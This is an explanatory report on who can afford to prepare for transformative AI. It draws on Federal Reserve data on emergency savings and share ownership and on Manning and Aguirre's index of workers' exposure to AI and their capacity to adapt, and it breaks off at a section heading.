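# Who can afford to prepare for transformative AI, and what that implies

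## What does it mean to prepare for transformative AI, and what does it cost?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. The comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose definition adds that the change would happen much faster than the industrial revolution did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) repeats his definition.

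Preparing for transformative AI means giving something up now to be better placed if it comes. A household can save, buy shares, learn a trade or move to another city. A firm can reorganise its work around the technology, and a government can build up reserves or rewrite its tax and benefit rules in advance. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging this kind of preparation. One of its organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, argued in the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give only a few years. If Korinek is right, a lot depends on who has the means to act quickly.

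### A spell of displacement, or a lasting fall in wages

Sensible preparation depends on what AI does to the demand for human work, and economists describe two very different outcomes.

The milder possibility is a period of displacement followed by new work. Displacement means losing a job because a machine now does the work or because nobody wants the work done anymore. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, meaning unemployment as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. Berger does expect years and probably decades of disruption, in which particular roles will sometimes change very fast, wages will fall for many of the people affected, and new openings will appear elsewhere. The harm can last longer for workers than for the economy. Manning and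 Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review studies in which the earnings of people who lost their jobs were still depressed more than a decade later.

The harsher outcome is a lasting fall in what human labour earns. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a model of this by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the model, once AI can do a job, nobody will pay a person much more than the cost of the computing needed to replicate that person's skills, so wages converge on that cost. That cost could be above or below today's pay, depending on how much computing it takes to replace a given worker and how cheap computing gets. Labour income (what people earn by working) still shrinks towards zero as a share of the total, and nearly everything goes to capital income (what people earn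 from owning things such as shares, property or machines). Korinek argues in a lecture, *the economics of transformative ai*, that for most of history land was scarce and workers were easy to replace, that the industrial revolution reversed this, and that AI could reverse it again by making labour reproducible.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), on whether human thinking remains essential to production. As long as some necessary tasks need a person, scarce human work limits how much the whole economy can produce. Once none do, that limit disappears, along with the bargaining power it gave workers. The outcome can also depend on who produces AI. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall in absolute terms while AI spreads. If those workers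 also do some of the work of producing AI, the transition ends and their wages settle at a constant fraction of GDP. If only the workers whose skills AI complements produce it, the transition never ends, even though the technology is equally productive in both cases.

A fall in labour's share of income is also different from a fall in pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, models three paths for the US economy to 2030. In the most extreme, labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP ends up about a third larger than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60, total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, a point central to Tabarrok's *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). That holds for the total, but in the same scenario nearly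 one in five people in cognitive work has no job, and total unemployment is close to 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the middle scenario, unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent. Some occupations can therefore suffer a lasting loss even if wages as a whole hold up.

### What each kind of preparation covers

Liquid savings, which a household can spend at once without borrowing or selling property, are well suited to covering a temporary loss of income. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that Danish households cut their spending by 30 percent of the income they lost after a layoff, and that liquid balances supplied half of their self-insurance. Savings also let people search longer for a job, but they do much less to raise the pay people end up with. In another study, severance worth two months of earnings lengthened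 the search but produced no economically significant gain in wages. If the fall in wages is lasting, savings eventually run out.

Owning capital can hedge against a lasting fall in wages, meaning that it pays off in the same circumstances that cause the loss. If income moves from workers to owners, a worker who is also an owner gets some of it back. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an extreme case in which AI replaces all human labour on arrival, and the income from that labour goes to households according to the wealth each holds that day. In the baseline case, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more, and one with no capital would get nothing. Households therefore all try to save early, but the total to be divided is fixed, so none gets a larger share by doing so and all have consumed less. The allocation rule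 is an assumption, and Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would enforce it. Under that rule, when a household buys capital might matter as much as whether it buys. Shares are less useful for getting through a spell out of work, since their owner may have to sell in a slump.

Learning new skills helps displaced workers, provided the new job outlasts the old one. In a study cited by Manning and Aguirre, displaced workers who moved into more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less skilled jobs never did. If AI keeps taking over the occupations people retrain for, each course will help for less time. Moving to another area helps when there are jobs elsewhere, and in Swedish data, displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more than those in dense ones. But moving cannot help much if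 the value of labour falls everywhere.

Firms prepare mostly by investing. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that large companies see little gain from AI until they pay to reorganise their data and supply the models with context (Zhao Ying, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese report of the event). That investment is worth making in either outcome, but a firm needs reserves to cover the period between paying these costs and seeing the gains. Governments need to prepare differently for each outcome. Reserves can fund benefits during a temporary period of displacement, but a lasting fall in wages reduces tax revenue. In Restrepo's long-run economy, as Agrawal and colleagues note, taxes on labour income stop working altogether, so preparing for it means changing what the state taxes.

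Individuals would need much less of this if they could insure against AI as they do against fire, but private insurers generally do not cover a fall in one's own wage. Economists call this a problem of incomplete markets, in which people have to bear some risks because they cannot insure or trade them away. Two public substitutes come up often, one for each of the two outcomes. Transition insurance pays displaced workers while they look for work or train, or makes up part of a lower wage. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets, unlike universal basic income, which is a regular cash payment.

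### Money, time, credit and information

Each of these steps takes money, time, or both. Moving to a more expensive city requires a deposit on a flat. A course requires tuition as well as evenings and weekends, which a parent with two jobs may not have free. Earning back the cost of the course takes years of work, and a 60-year-old may not have enough working years left.

Credit can substitute for savings, and for people with steady salaries it often does. But lenders look at current income, and someone who applies after a layoff has none to show. People who cannot borrow against future income face what economists call a borrowing constraint, and they have to cut spending when their income falls. Anyone who expects to need a loan therefore has to arrange it while still employed, which takes some foresight.

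Information is the easiest of the four to overlook. Households need it to decide how to save, because cash for a six-month gap in income does little against a lasting fall in wages, and a portfolio held entirely in technology shares is poor protection against a layoff in a market crash. They also need it to choose training. Research that Manning and Aguirre cite finds that occupation-specific training pays better for people who stay in their field, while general training makes it easier to leave, so choosing between them requires a view about which occupations will last.

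Because these resources are unevenly spread, workers with the same exposure to AI can differ in how vulnerable they are. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not measure how much people in that job use AI now (several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on use, according to a Brookings review of recent research), and it does not predict that the job will disappear. Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to get through a job loss, judged by savings, age, transferable skills and local jobs. Manning and Aguirre call an occupation vulnerable only when it combines high exposure with low adaptive capacity. A lawyer and a legal secretary in the same office might both be highly exposed, but if the lawyer has enough savings to cover a year's spending and the secretary has enough for two weeks, the secretary would have much less time to find new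 work before running out of money.

### The arithmetic of lead time

Suppose two households each want to save enough to cover three months of spending. The time each one needs is its target divided by what it can save each month.

The first household takes home $4,200 a month, spends $4,000 and saves $200. Its target is $12,000, so it needs 60 months. The second takes home $12,000 a month, spends $9,000 and saves $3,000. Its target is $27,000, more than twice as large, but it needs only nine months because it saves fifteen times as much as the first household on a little under three times the income.

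Unexpected expenses also widen the gap, since a $1,200 car repair sets the first household back six months and the second about twelve days. Cutting spending both raises monthly savings and lowers the target. If the first household could live on $3,800 a month, it would save $400 a month towards a target of $11,400 and reach it in 28 and a half months. But a family on $4,200 a month may not have $200 to cut.

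Preparing for a lasting fall in wages would take both households much longer than preparing for a spell of displacement. If each wanted enough capital to cover its current spending by withdrawing 4 percent a year, and its savings earned 5 percent a year above inflation, the richer household would need about 32 years and the poorer one more than 65. A good salary lets a household protect itself quickly against a layoff, but is not enough on its own to protect it quickly against a lasting fall in wages.

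### How much warning there may be

Well-informed people disagree by a decade about when transformative AI will arrive. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel argues that AI research resembles the well-defined mathematical problems that AI now solves in bulk, so AI will soon speed up its own development. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed stock of computers, can set off a runaway acceleration, and puts the chance of one before 2029 at around 20 percent. The two forecasts are for slightly different events,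 since AI could match every expert some time before it does every job.

Whether the household that saves $200 a month can prepare in time depends on which forecast is right. If it started in December 2026, it would reach its target in December 2031, eight years before Erdil's median. By 2030, Patel's date, it would have about $7,400, or less than two months of spending. The household that saves $3,000 a month would reach its target by September 2027.

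Layoffs may also come later than the technology that causes them. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Joseph Briggs of the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could displace one worker in 11, and his finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If that pattern holds, jobs would hold up for a while and then many would disappear at once, when credit is tight and few firms are hiring. A calm labour market would therefore be weak evidence that there is plenty of time left to prepare.

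The US labour market in late 2026 is fairly calm. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, after an October gain that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated at 165,000 (*The Employment Situation*, 2026). The low unemployment rate makes the market look somewhat stronger than it is. The labour force shrank by a million over the year (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*) and the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number in work barely changed. Hourly wages rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent, which makes saving harder.

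AI's effect on employment is hard to detect. A Yale Budget Lab analysis of 14 October found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier studies conflict. In payroll records that Brookings discusses, employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations, but in a national household survey, unemployment rose less for exposed workers. A third group of researchers found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that rising interest rates were a cause. The wave of AI layoffs that many expected in 2026 did not come. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman regards the wave as delayed and expects one more year of a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which few workers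 lose their jobs but those who do have trouble finding new ones.

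## Which households have savings and shares to fall back on?

When few firms are hiring, a worker who loses a job may go months without pay, and how well the household copes depends at first on how much money it can access. The best regular US evidence on this is the Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking, which the Federal Reserve has run every autumn since 2013. For the latest round, the polling firm Ipsos questioned 12,934 adults, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed survey reveals cracks beneath stable surface of US financial health* (2026). The interviews ran from 17 to 28 October 2025, and the Fed published the results in May 2026.

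### Three months of expenses

In the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 55 percent of people said they had set aside a "rainy day" fund that would cover three months of expenses if they lost their main source of income. Another 15 percent could have covered the three months by borrowing, selling something or drawing on other savings. The remaining 30 percent, some 80 million people, could not have covered them by any of these means. The share with a fund has fallen from 59 percent in 2021, though it did not change between 2024 and 2025.

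| Family income | Have a three-month fund (all adults) | Have a retirement account (non-retired adults) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $25,000 | 21% | 15% |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 39% | 38% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 55% | 65% |
| $100,000 or more | 75% | 89% |

Both kinds of saving rise with income, and retirement accounts rise faster. The 21 percent of the lowest income group who have a fund probably include many retired people who live on small pensions but have money in the bank, since 71 percent of people aged 60 or over have a fund. A quarter of adults in families with incomes of $100,000 or more have no fund.

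Age makes almost as much difference as income. Only 37 percent of adults under 30 have three months of expenses saved, compared with 49 percent of those aged 30 to 44. Many young people can also fall back on their parents, which the survey question doesn't cover. Among adults under 30, 49 percent live with a parent, and 47 percent had help with some expense from outside the household in the previous year. How much parents can help depends on their own finances. Savings also differ by race and ethnicity: 68 percent of Asian and 61 percent of white adults have three months of expenses saved, compared with 43 percent of Hispanic and 38 percent of Black adults. Among disabled adults, 40 percent do. Disabled people are less likely to have a job, and the Fed points out that some benefits also cut off people whose savings exceed a limit, which discourages them from saving.

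The widest gap is between people who have money left at the end of the month and people who do not. Among those who always have some left over, 86 percent have a three-month fund, compared with 13 percent of those who never do. This is partly arithmetic, since a household with nothing left over has nothing to save, but it affects how useful an early warning would be. A household told that AI may take its main earner's job in three years would still lack the $200 a month it would need to start preparing. Money already saved is also hard to keep. In the year before the survey, 59 percent of adults had at least one major unexpected expense, and 30 percent had to repair or replace a vehicle.

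### What people say they would do, and what they could do

These answers are about a hypothetical layoff, and another part of the same survey gives a reason to treat them with caution. Asked how they would pay an unexpected $400 bill, 63 percent of adults said they would use cash, savings or a credit card that they would pay off at the next statement. Some of the other 37 percent evidently have the cash but prefer to carry the bill on a card and keep the cash for something else, though commentators often assume that none of them have $400. When the Fed asked for the largest emergency expense people could handle right now from savings alone, 70 percent named a figure of $500 or more. Only 12 percent said they could not pay the $400 at all.

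The three-month figure, by contrast, may be too high. While 55 percent of adults said they had a fund to cover three months of expenses, only half said they could cover a $2,000 expense from savings right now, and three months of expenses would come to far more than $2,000 for most families. The Fed suggests that some people were counting money they would use only after losing a job, such as a retirement account. If so, fewer than 55 percent have three months of expenses in cash.

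Questions like these also cannot show how far people would cut their spending, how long they would be out of work, or whether a relative would help. To learn that, researchers have to study what happens after real layoffs, as in the Danish study that Manning and Aguirre cite. The Fed's answers are more useful for ranking groups than for predicting how many months any one household could get by.

### Who owns shares

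Cash covers a gap in pay, but protection against a lasting fall in wages would have to come from owning capital, which for most households means shares. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), another Federal Reserve study, measures these holdings in dollars. It reports the latest Survey of Consumer Finances, which has collected detailed data on what American families own and owe every three years since 1989.

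About 56 percent of families own shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 percent in 2022, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026). Only 19 percent own individual shares. Among these families, the median holding is $30,000, but the average is $524,300 because a few very large portfolios pull it up.

Most other families own shares through retirement accounts, mainly 401(k) plans, which employers run, and individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people open themselves. The survey found that 54.9 percent of families had one, with a median balance of $106,000 (Revell, 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). On a wider definition, 65.1 percent of working-age families have a retirement plan (Beren, 2026, *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan, Up From 64.4%*).

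The median balance of $106,000 might get a family through a layoff, but it is small as a replacement for wages. If a family withdrew 4 percent a year, the rate used in the previous section, it would get $4,240, or about $350 a month. Nearly half of families have no such account, and half of those with one hold less than the median, so almost three-quarters of families could not withdraw even that much at that rate.

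The Fed also estimates every quarter how wealth is divided between richer and poorer households, in its Distributional Financial Accounts. In the second quarter of 2026 the richest 1 percent held 32.5 percent of net worth, the highest figure since the series began in 1989, and the bottom half held 2.3 percent, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Share ownership is much more unequal, with the top 1 percent holding 50.9 percent of company shares and mutual funds and the bottom half 0.6 percent, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The top tenth own 88 percent of shares outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026), so the rest of the top tenth hold roughly 37 percent, and the households between the bottom half and the top tenth hold roughly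 11 percent.

| Wealth group | Part of all net worth | Part of all company shares and mutual funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Households above the middle but outside the top tenth (the third row) hold over a quarter of the country's wealth but only about a ninth of the shares. Much of what they own is in their homes and pensions. The bottom half's wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes, so a fall in house prices can greatly reduce it. Its portion of the country's wealth fell below 1 percent after the housing crash of the late 2000s and has only partly recovered.

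The bottom half of American households own $374 billion in shares, while the top 1 percent own $32.9 trillion, according to *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026). *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (Kiowa County Press) puts the number of households in the bottom half at 67.7 million in an earlier quarter, which gives an average of about $5,500 each. The average for the 1.4 million households at the top is more than $23 million.

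The table's category for shares includes stakes in private corporations as well as listed ones, which raises the top group's portion, and leaves out the balances of workplace pension accounts, which the Fed counts separately, according to the announcements page of the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*. Many middle-wealth families hold most of their shares in those accounts, so the table overstates inequality in total share ownership. The quarterly figures are also partly forecasts, because the Fed takes the division of wealth from the three-yearly survey and projects it forward until the next one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

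The bottom half's 0.6 percent is less certain than the other figures. FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held*, a page from the St. Louis Fed's database, shows that in June 2026 the Fed's estimate for the first quarter was 1.1 percent. The difference is more likely due to a revision than to the poorer half of the country losing nearly half its stake in three months. On either figure, a rise in share prices that came with AI would do very little for these households.

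Wealth also rises with age. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, and the youngest families have lost wealth since 2022, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). International Business Times' *Young Families Lost Wealth While Older Americans Got Richer* (2026) puts the typical net worth of the oldest group at more than 15 times that of the youngest. Young families have always had less because they have had less time to save, but they also have the most working years ahead, and so the most to lose from a lasting fall in wages.

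### Why a portfolio is a poor rainy-day fund

Emergency savings need to be available in full when a household loses its pay. Shares grow faster than cash over long periods, but a worker laid off in a slump may have to sell them when their price is down. The household from the previous section spends $4,000 a month and has $12,000 saved, enough for three months. If it kept that money in shares and the market fell 35 percent before a layoff, it would have $7,800 left, enough for less than two months.

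More money than ever is exposed to this risk. Shares made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). (Whether shares would make up for wages lost to AI in particular is a separate question, which depends on which companies gain.)

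Withdrawing money early from a retirement account is also expensive. In the United States, a worker under 59½ who takes money from a traditional 401(k) generally owes income tax on it plus a 10 percent penalty. Someone who withdraws $10,000 and pays income tax at 12 percent keeps $7,800. Left in the account for 25 years, the $10,000 would have grown to about $34,000 at 5 percent a year above inflation. Workers who leave a job in or after the year they turn 55 can usually withdraw from that employer's plan without the penalty.

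The Federal Reserve found that 9 percent of non-retired adults who had been laid off in the previous year cashed money out of a retirement account, compared with 4 percent of other non-retirees. They were also about twice as likely to have cut their regular contributions (15 percent against 7), though some of that is automatic because contributions come out of pay. Similar shares of the two groups borrowed from their accounts (6 percent against 5), perhaps because 401(k) plans lend mainly to current employees.

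Nine percent is the share of everyone who had a layoff, including those with no account to cash out. About 61 percent of non-retired adults have one. If laid-off workers are as likely to have an account, roughly one in seven of those with an account cashed some of it out. The true proportion is probably higher, because people who lose jobs tend to have lower incomes and fewer accounts. These figures don't include the amounts withdrawn, so they can't show whether people took out small sums or whole balances.

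Cashing out is sometimes reasonable. Carrying the same bills on a credit card at 20 percent interest would cost as much as the 10 percent penalty within six months, and a year with little pay usually means a lower tax rate on the withdrawal. But cashing out uses up capital the household would need if wages never recovered. Only 24 percent of those who had cashed out thought their retirement saving was on track, compared with 35 percent of non-retirees overall, though some who cashed out were no doubt behind before they lost their jobs.

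### Where the state stands in for savings

How much a household needs to save depends on what the government pays when a job ends. In most American states, unemployment benefits replace about half of previous pay, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks, and a few states stop after about 12. Well under half of unemployed Americans receive benefits at any one time. In Germany, unemployment insurance pays 60 percent of previous net pay, or 67 percent for parents, usually for up to a year, or up to two years for the oldest workers.

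The household with $12,000 in savings takes home $4,200 a month. Its savings would last three months with no benefit, about six on a benefit worth half its take-home pay, and about eight at the German rate of 60 percent. A German family can therefore keep much less in the bank than an American one and be just as safe against a spell out of work, so comparing countries by the percentage of people with three months' savings can mislead. Private savings still matter where benefits are generous. Denmark has some of the most generous unemployment insurance in the world, yet laid-off households there still cut their spending, and they would have cut it further without cash of their own.

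In India most people work informally, without a contract or unemployment insurance, so when they lose work they usually lose all the income from it at once. The state guarantees rural households some days of paid manual labour each year, but this does little for office workers in cities. Families fall back on relatives, or sell or pawn gold. Much of their other wealth is in land and housing that they cannot sell quickly. Employees of larger firms have a provident fund, a compulsory retirement account that they can draw on when they are out of work. Like Americans who cash out a 401(k), they then have less for retirement.

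## Which workers are exposed to AI and least able to adjust?

How well a worker gets through a layoff depends on more than savings. A 60-year-old secretary in a small town may have a year's spending in the bank and still struggle to find a similar job, while a 30-year-old marketing manager in Chicago with no savings may find one in a month. In January 2026, Manning and Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI published an index of adaptive capacity that combines savings with three other characteristics, and compared it with exposure to AI for most American occupations.

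### How the index works

The index scores occupations, not individual people. Each score has four components.

Manning and Aguirre measure savings as total wealth minus the value tied up in homes, businesses and vehicles, and minus unsecured debt such as credit card balances. They find the median for each occupation in a Census Bureau survey, pooling data from 2022 to 2024, and take its logarithm, so that going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. The measure includes retirement accounts, so some of this "liquid" wealth is subject to a penalty for early withdrawal.

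Skill transferability measures how closely an occupation resembles the other jobs its workers might move into. The data are the Labor Department's ratings of how important each skill and activity is in each job. Manning and Aguirre compute the similarity (S) between each pair of occupations, then average it over all possible destinations, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people (E) and that the government projects will grow (g) by 2034:

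T = Σ E × S × (1 + g) ÷ Σ E × (1 + g)

Suppose there were only two destinations, each with a million workers. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is projected to shrink by 10 percent, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and is projected to grow by 10 percent. Transferability is then (0.81 + 0.66) ÷ 2 = 0.735, compared with 0.75 without adjusting for growth. Projected growth therefore makes little difference unless it is very large.

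The other two components are geographic density and age. Geographic density is the average number of workers per square mile (again in logarithms) in the urban areas where people in the occupation work. It matters because big labour markets offer more alternatives. Age is the proportion of workers who are 55 or over. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44.

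To combine the four components, Manning and Aguirre trim extreme values and convert each component to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an occupation differs from the average. They reverse the sign for age, because an older workforce lowers capacity, and take a simple average. An occupation with Z-scores of +1.0 for savings, −0.6 for transferability, +0.2 for density and −1.0 for age (after the reversal) would average −0.1, slightly below the norm despite its high savings. They then convert these averages to a ranking from 0 to 100, where a score of 75 means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of American workers.

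The index covers 356 occupations, which account for 95.9 percent of the workforce. About 15 percent of occupations had no skill ratings, so Manning and Aguirre estimated the ratings from similar jobs.

Exposure is measured separately, using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less. A task counts fully if the model is enough by itself and half if it needs additional software. The most exposed quarter of workers are in occupations that score 46 percent or more.

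### Two jobs with the same exposure

Financial and investment analysts (341,000 workers) and payroll clerks (157,000) both have an exposure score of 50 percent.

Analysts have an adaptive capacity score of 99, and payroll clerks have a score of 15. An analyst who loses a job to software is, on average, better prepared for it than almost any other worker in the country, while a payroll clerk is worse prepared than about 85 percent of workers. Larger occupations with similar exposure also differ widely in capacity. Marketing managers have an exposure of 60 percent and a capacity score of 100, while the 1.7 million general secretaries and administrative assistants have an exposure of 59 percent and a capacity score of 14.

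Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers are well paid and have plenty of savings, but their ability to adjust ranks only moderately among highly exposed occupations because their skills are specialised or they tend to be older.

### Most exposed workers are better placed than average

Across all 356 occupations, exposure to AI and capacity to adjust rise together, with a correlation of 0.502. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, compared with about 18.6 million if the two measures were unrelated. This overlap may limit how far a wave of AI layoffs would cut spending across the economy.

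Workers who are more exposed to AI tend to be better able to adjust, mostly because they have more savings and live in denser areas. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with population density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Language models are good at office work, which tends to pay well and to be in cities. Exposed occupations also have slightly older workforces, which makes it harder for them to adjust.

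Manning and Aguirre classify 6.1 million workers, 4.2 percent of the workforce in their sample, as vulnerable, meaning that their occupations are in the top quarter for exposure to AI and the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. The group contains only ten occupations, and two of them, general office clerks (2.5 million) and general secretaries, account for more than two-thirds of its workers. The others include medical secretaries, insurance sales agents, and court and licence clerks. About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings article based on the paper.

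About 36 million workers are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adjust to a layoff, and some 30 million of them work in occupations less exposed to AI. A layoff would hurt them as much as it would hurt the other 6 million or so, but a language model is less likely to cause it.

Vulnerable workers are spread fairly evenly around the country. Across 927 urban areas, they average 3.9 percent of employment. Their share ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent, and in nine areas out of ten it is between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. The share is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, because universities and state governments employ many clerks. Small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma are also among the highest. The share is below average in San Jose (2.9 percent) and Seattle (3.1 percent), but big cities have the largest number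 of vulnerable workers because of their size.

Brookings finds this geographic spread somewhat encouraging, because a clerk who loses a job to AI may find plenty of other openings nearby. Competition from Chinese imports, by contrast, hit particular local labour markets very hard.

### How much depends on the cut-offs

Manning and Aguirre chose to count workers' capacity to adjust as low in the bottom quarter and high above the median. The 4.5 million highly exposed workers between those cut-offs are therefore classed as neither vulnerable nor well placed. Because the scores are published, others can redo the count with different cut-offs.

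| Occupations counted as having low capacity | Highly exposed workers in them |
| --- | --- |
| Bottom fifth | 2.3 million |
| Bottom quarter (Manning and Aguirre's choice) | 6.1 million |
| Bottom third | 7.4 million |
| Bottom half | 10.6 million |

Office clerks, who score 22, account for most of the big jump between the first two rows. The bottom third adds nearly a million receptionists, who score 30.

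The count also depends on how Manning and Aguirre build the index. Another version of their paper, which covers 300 occupations, finds 3.3 million vulnerable workers instead of 6.1 million. But the share of highly exposed workers with above-median capacity to adjust is similar, at 69 percent in that version and 71 percent in the January one. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), a replication that uses only public data, covers 388 occupations and finds a correlation of 0.474 between exposure and capacity to adjust. It uses the same method, so it checks the calculation but not the choice of what goes into the index. The finding that exposed workers are on average better able to adjust looks solid, but the 6.1 million estimate is better read as somewhere in the single-digit millions.

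The exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three leading models apply the most common rating method to identical tasks, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Manning and Aguirre use only the ranking of occupations to decide who is highly exposed, so it would not matter if one model rated everything higher. But agreement between the models was as low as 57 percent, and disagreement about particular tasks can move an occupation into or out of the highly exposed group.

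### What an occupation's average hides

Computer network architects score 99, but Manning and colleagues point out that this score covers both a 30-year-old in San Francisco with experience in several industries and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Savings also vary within occupations, since many well-paid households lack a three-month emergency fund. The savings figures are rough for small occupations because Manning and Aguirre include any with at least 15 survey respondents, and the median of 15 respondents is one person's wealth.

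Density is a national average for each occupation, so an office clerk in Laramie gets the same score as one in New York. The map of vulnerable workers therefore shows where the vulnerable occupations are, and it probably understates how much harder a layoff would be in a small town.

The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou reviewed an earlier draft and objected mainly that workers exposed to AI are not necessarily displaced by it. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), he argues that demand for workers tends to fall when a technology can do a little of everything in a job, but may even rise when it takes over a few tasks completely, because people can spend their time on the others.

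Papanikolaou also describes a study he co-wrote of American workers' earnings from 1980 to 2010. Even technologies that raised demand for an occupation reduced the earnings of many people already in it, while new entrants earned more. The losses were greatest for older workers and for people who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. He suggests that their pay reflected skills they could not easily use elsewhere. Such people often have savings and work in occupations that score high on the index, so they may get through a layoff without hardship and still lose more income than anyone else. The index measures their ability to avoid hardship much better than it measures how much income they would lose. Other evidence on these losses is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages and high school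 dropouts lost 3 percent, and another in which more educated workers had smaller losses.

Papanikolaou also questions leaving out housing, many households' main form of saving, and giving each component equal weight regardless of how much it helps after a layoff. Manning and Aguirre say they chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency.

### When many occupations shrink at once

The studies behind the index mostly follow people who lost jobs in local events, such as a plant closing, while the rest of the economy carried on. If AI affects many occupations at once, skill transferability is the component most likely to mislead, because a job scores higher for resembling other jobs whether or not AI can do those too. A web developer (score 97) could become a software tester (also 97), but both jobs are in the most exposed quarter. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*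 (2025) argues more generally that exposure should be assessed across the network of jobs that people move between, because large cuts in a few central occupations could close the routes out of many others.

An occupation with low exposure to AI is not necessarily a safe one to move into either. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care. AI can do little of that work, but if enough clerks arrived, they could change the prospects of everyone in the field.

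The speed of adoption matters for similar reasons. Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models faster and slower adoption that eliminate the same number of jobs in the end. Training places are limited, and wages in the receiving occupations fall as more people arrive. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 percent if it takes 4.4 years. The size of the effect depends on an assumed training capacity, but the workers are the same in both cases, so a worker's apparent capacity to adapt depends partly on how many others are adjusting at the same time.

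The index is therefore a much better guide to who could cope with temporary displacement than to who could cope with a lasting fall in wages. Three of its four components are about finding another job that pays about as well, which helps much less if pay falls everywhere. A lasting fall could even hurt young workers more than older ones, the reverse of what the index assumes, because, as Papanikolaou notes, future earnings are a much larger part of a young worker's total wealth.

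### People who never get the first job

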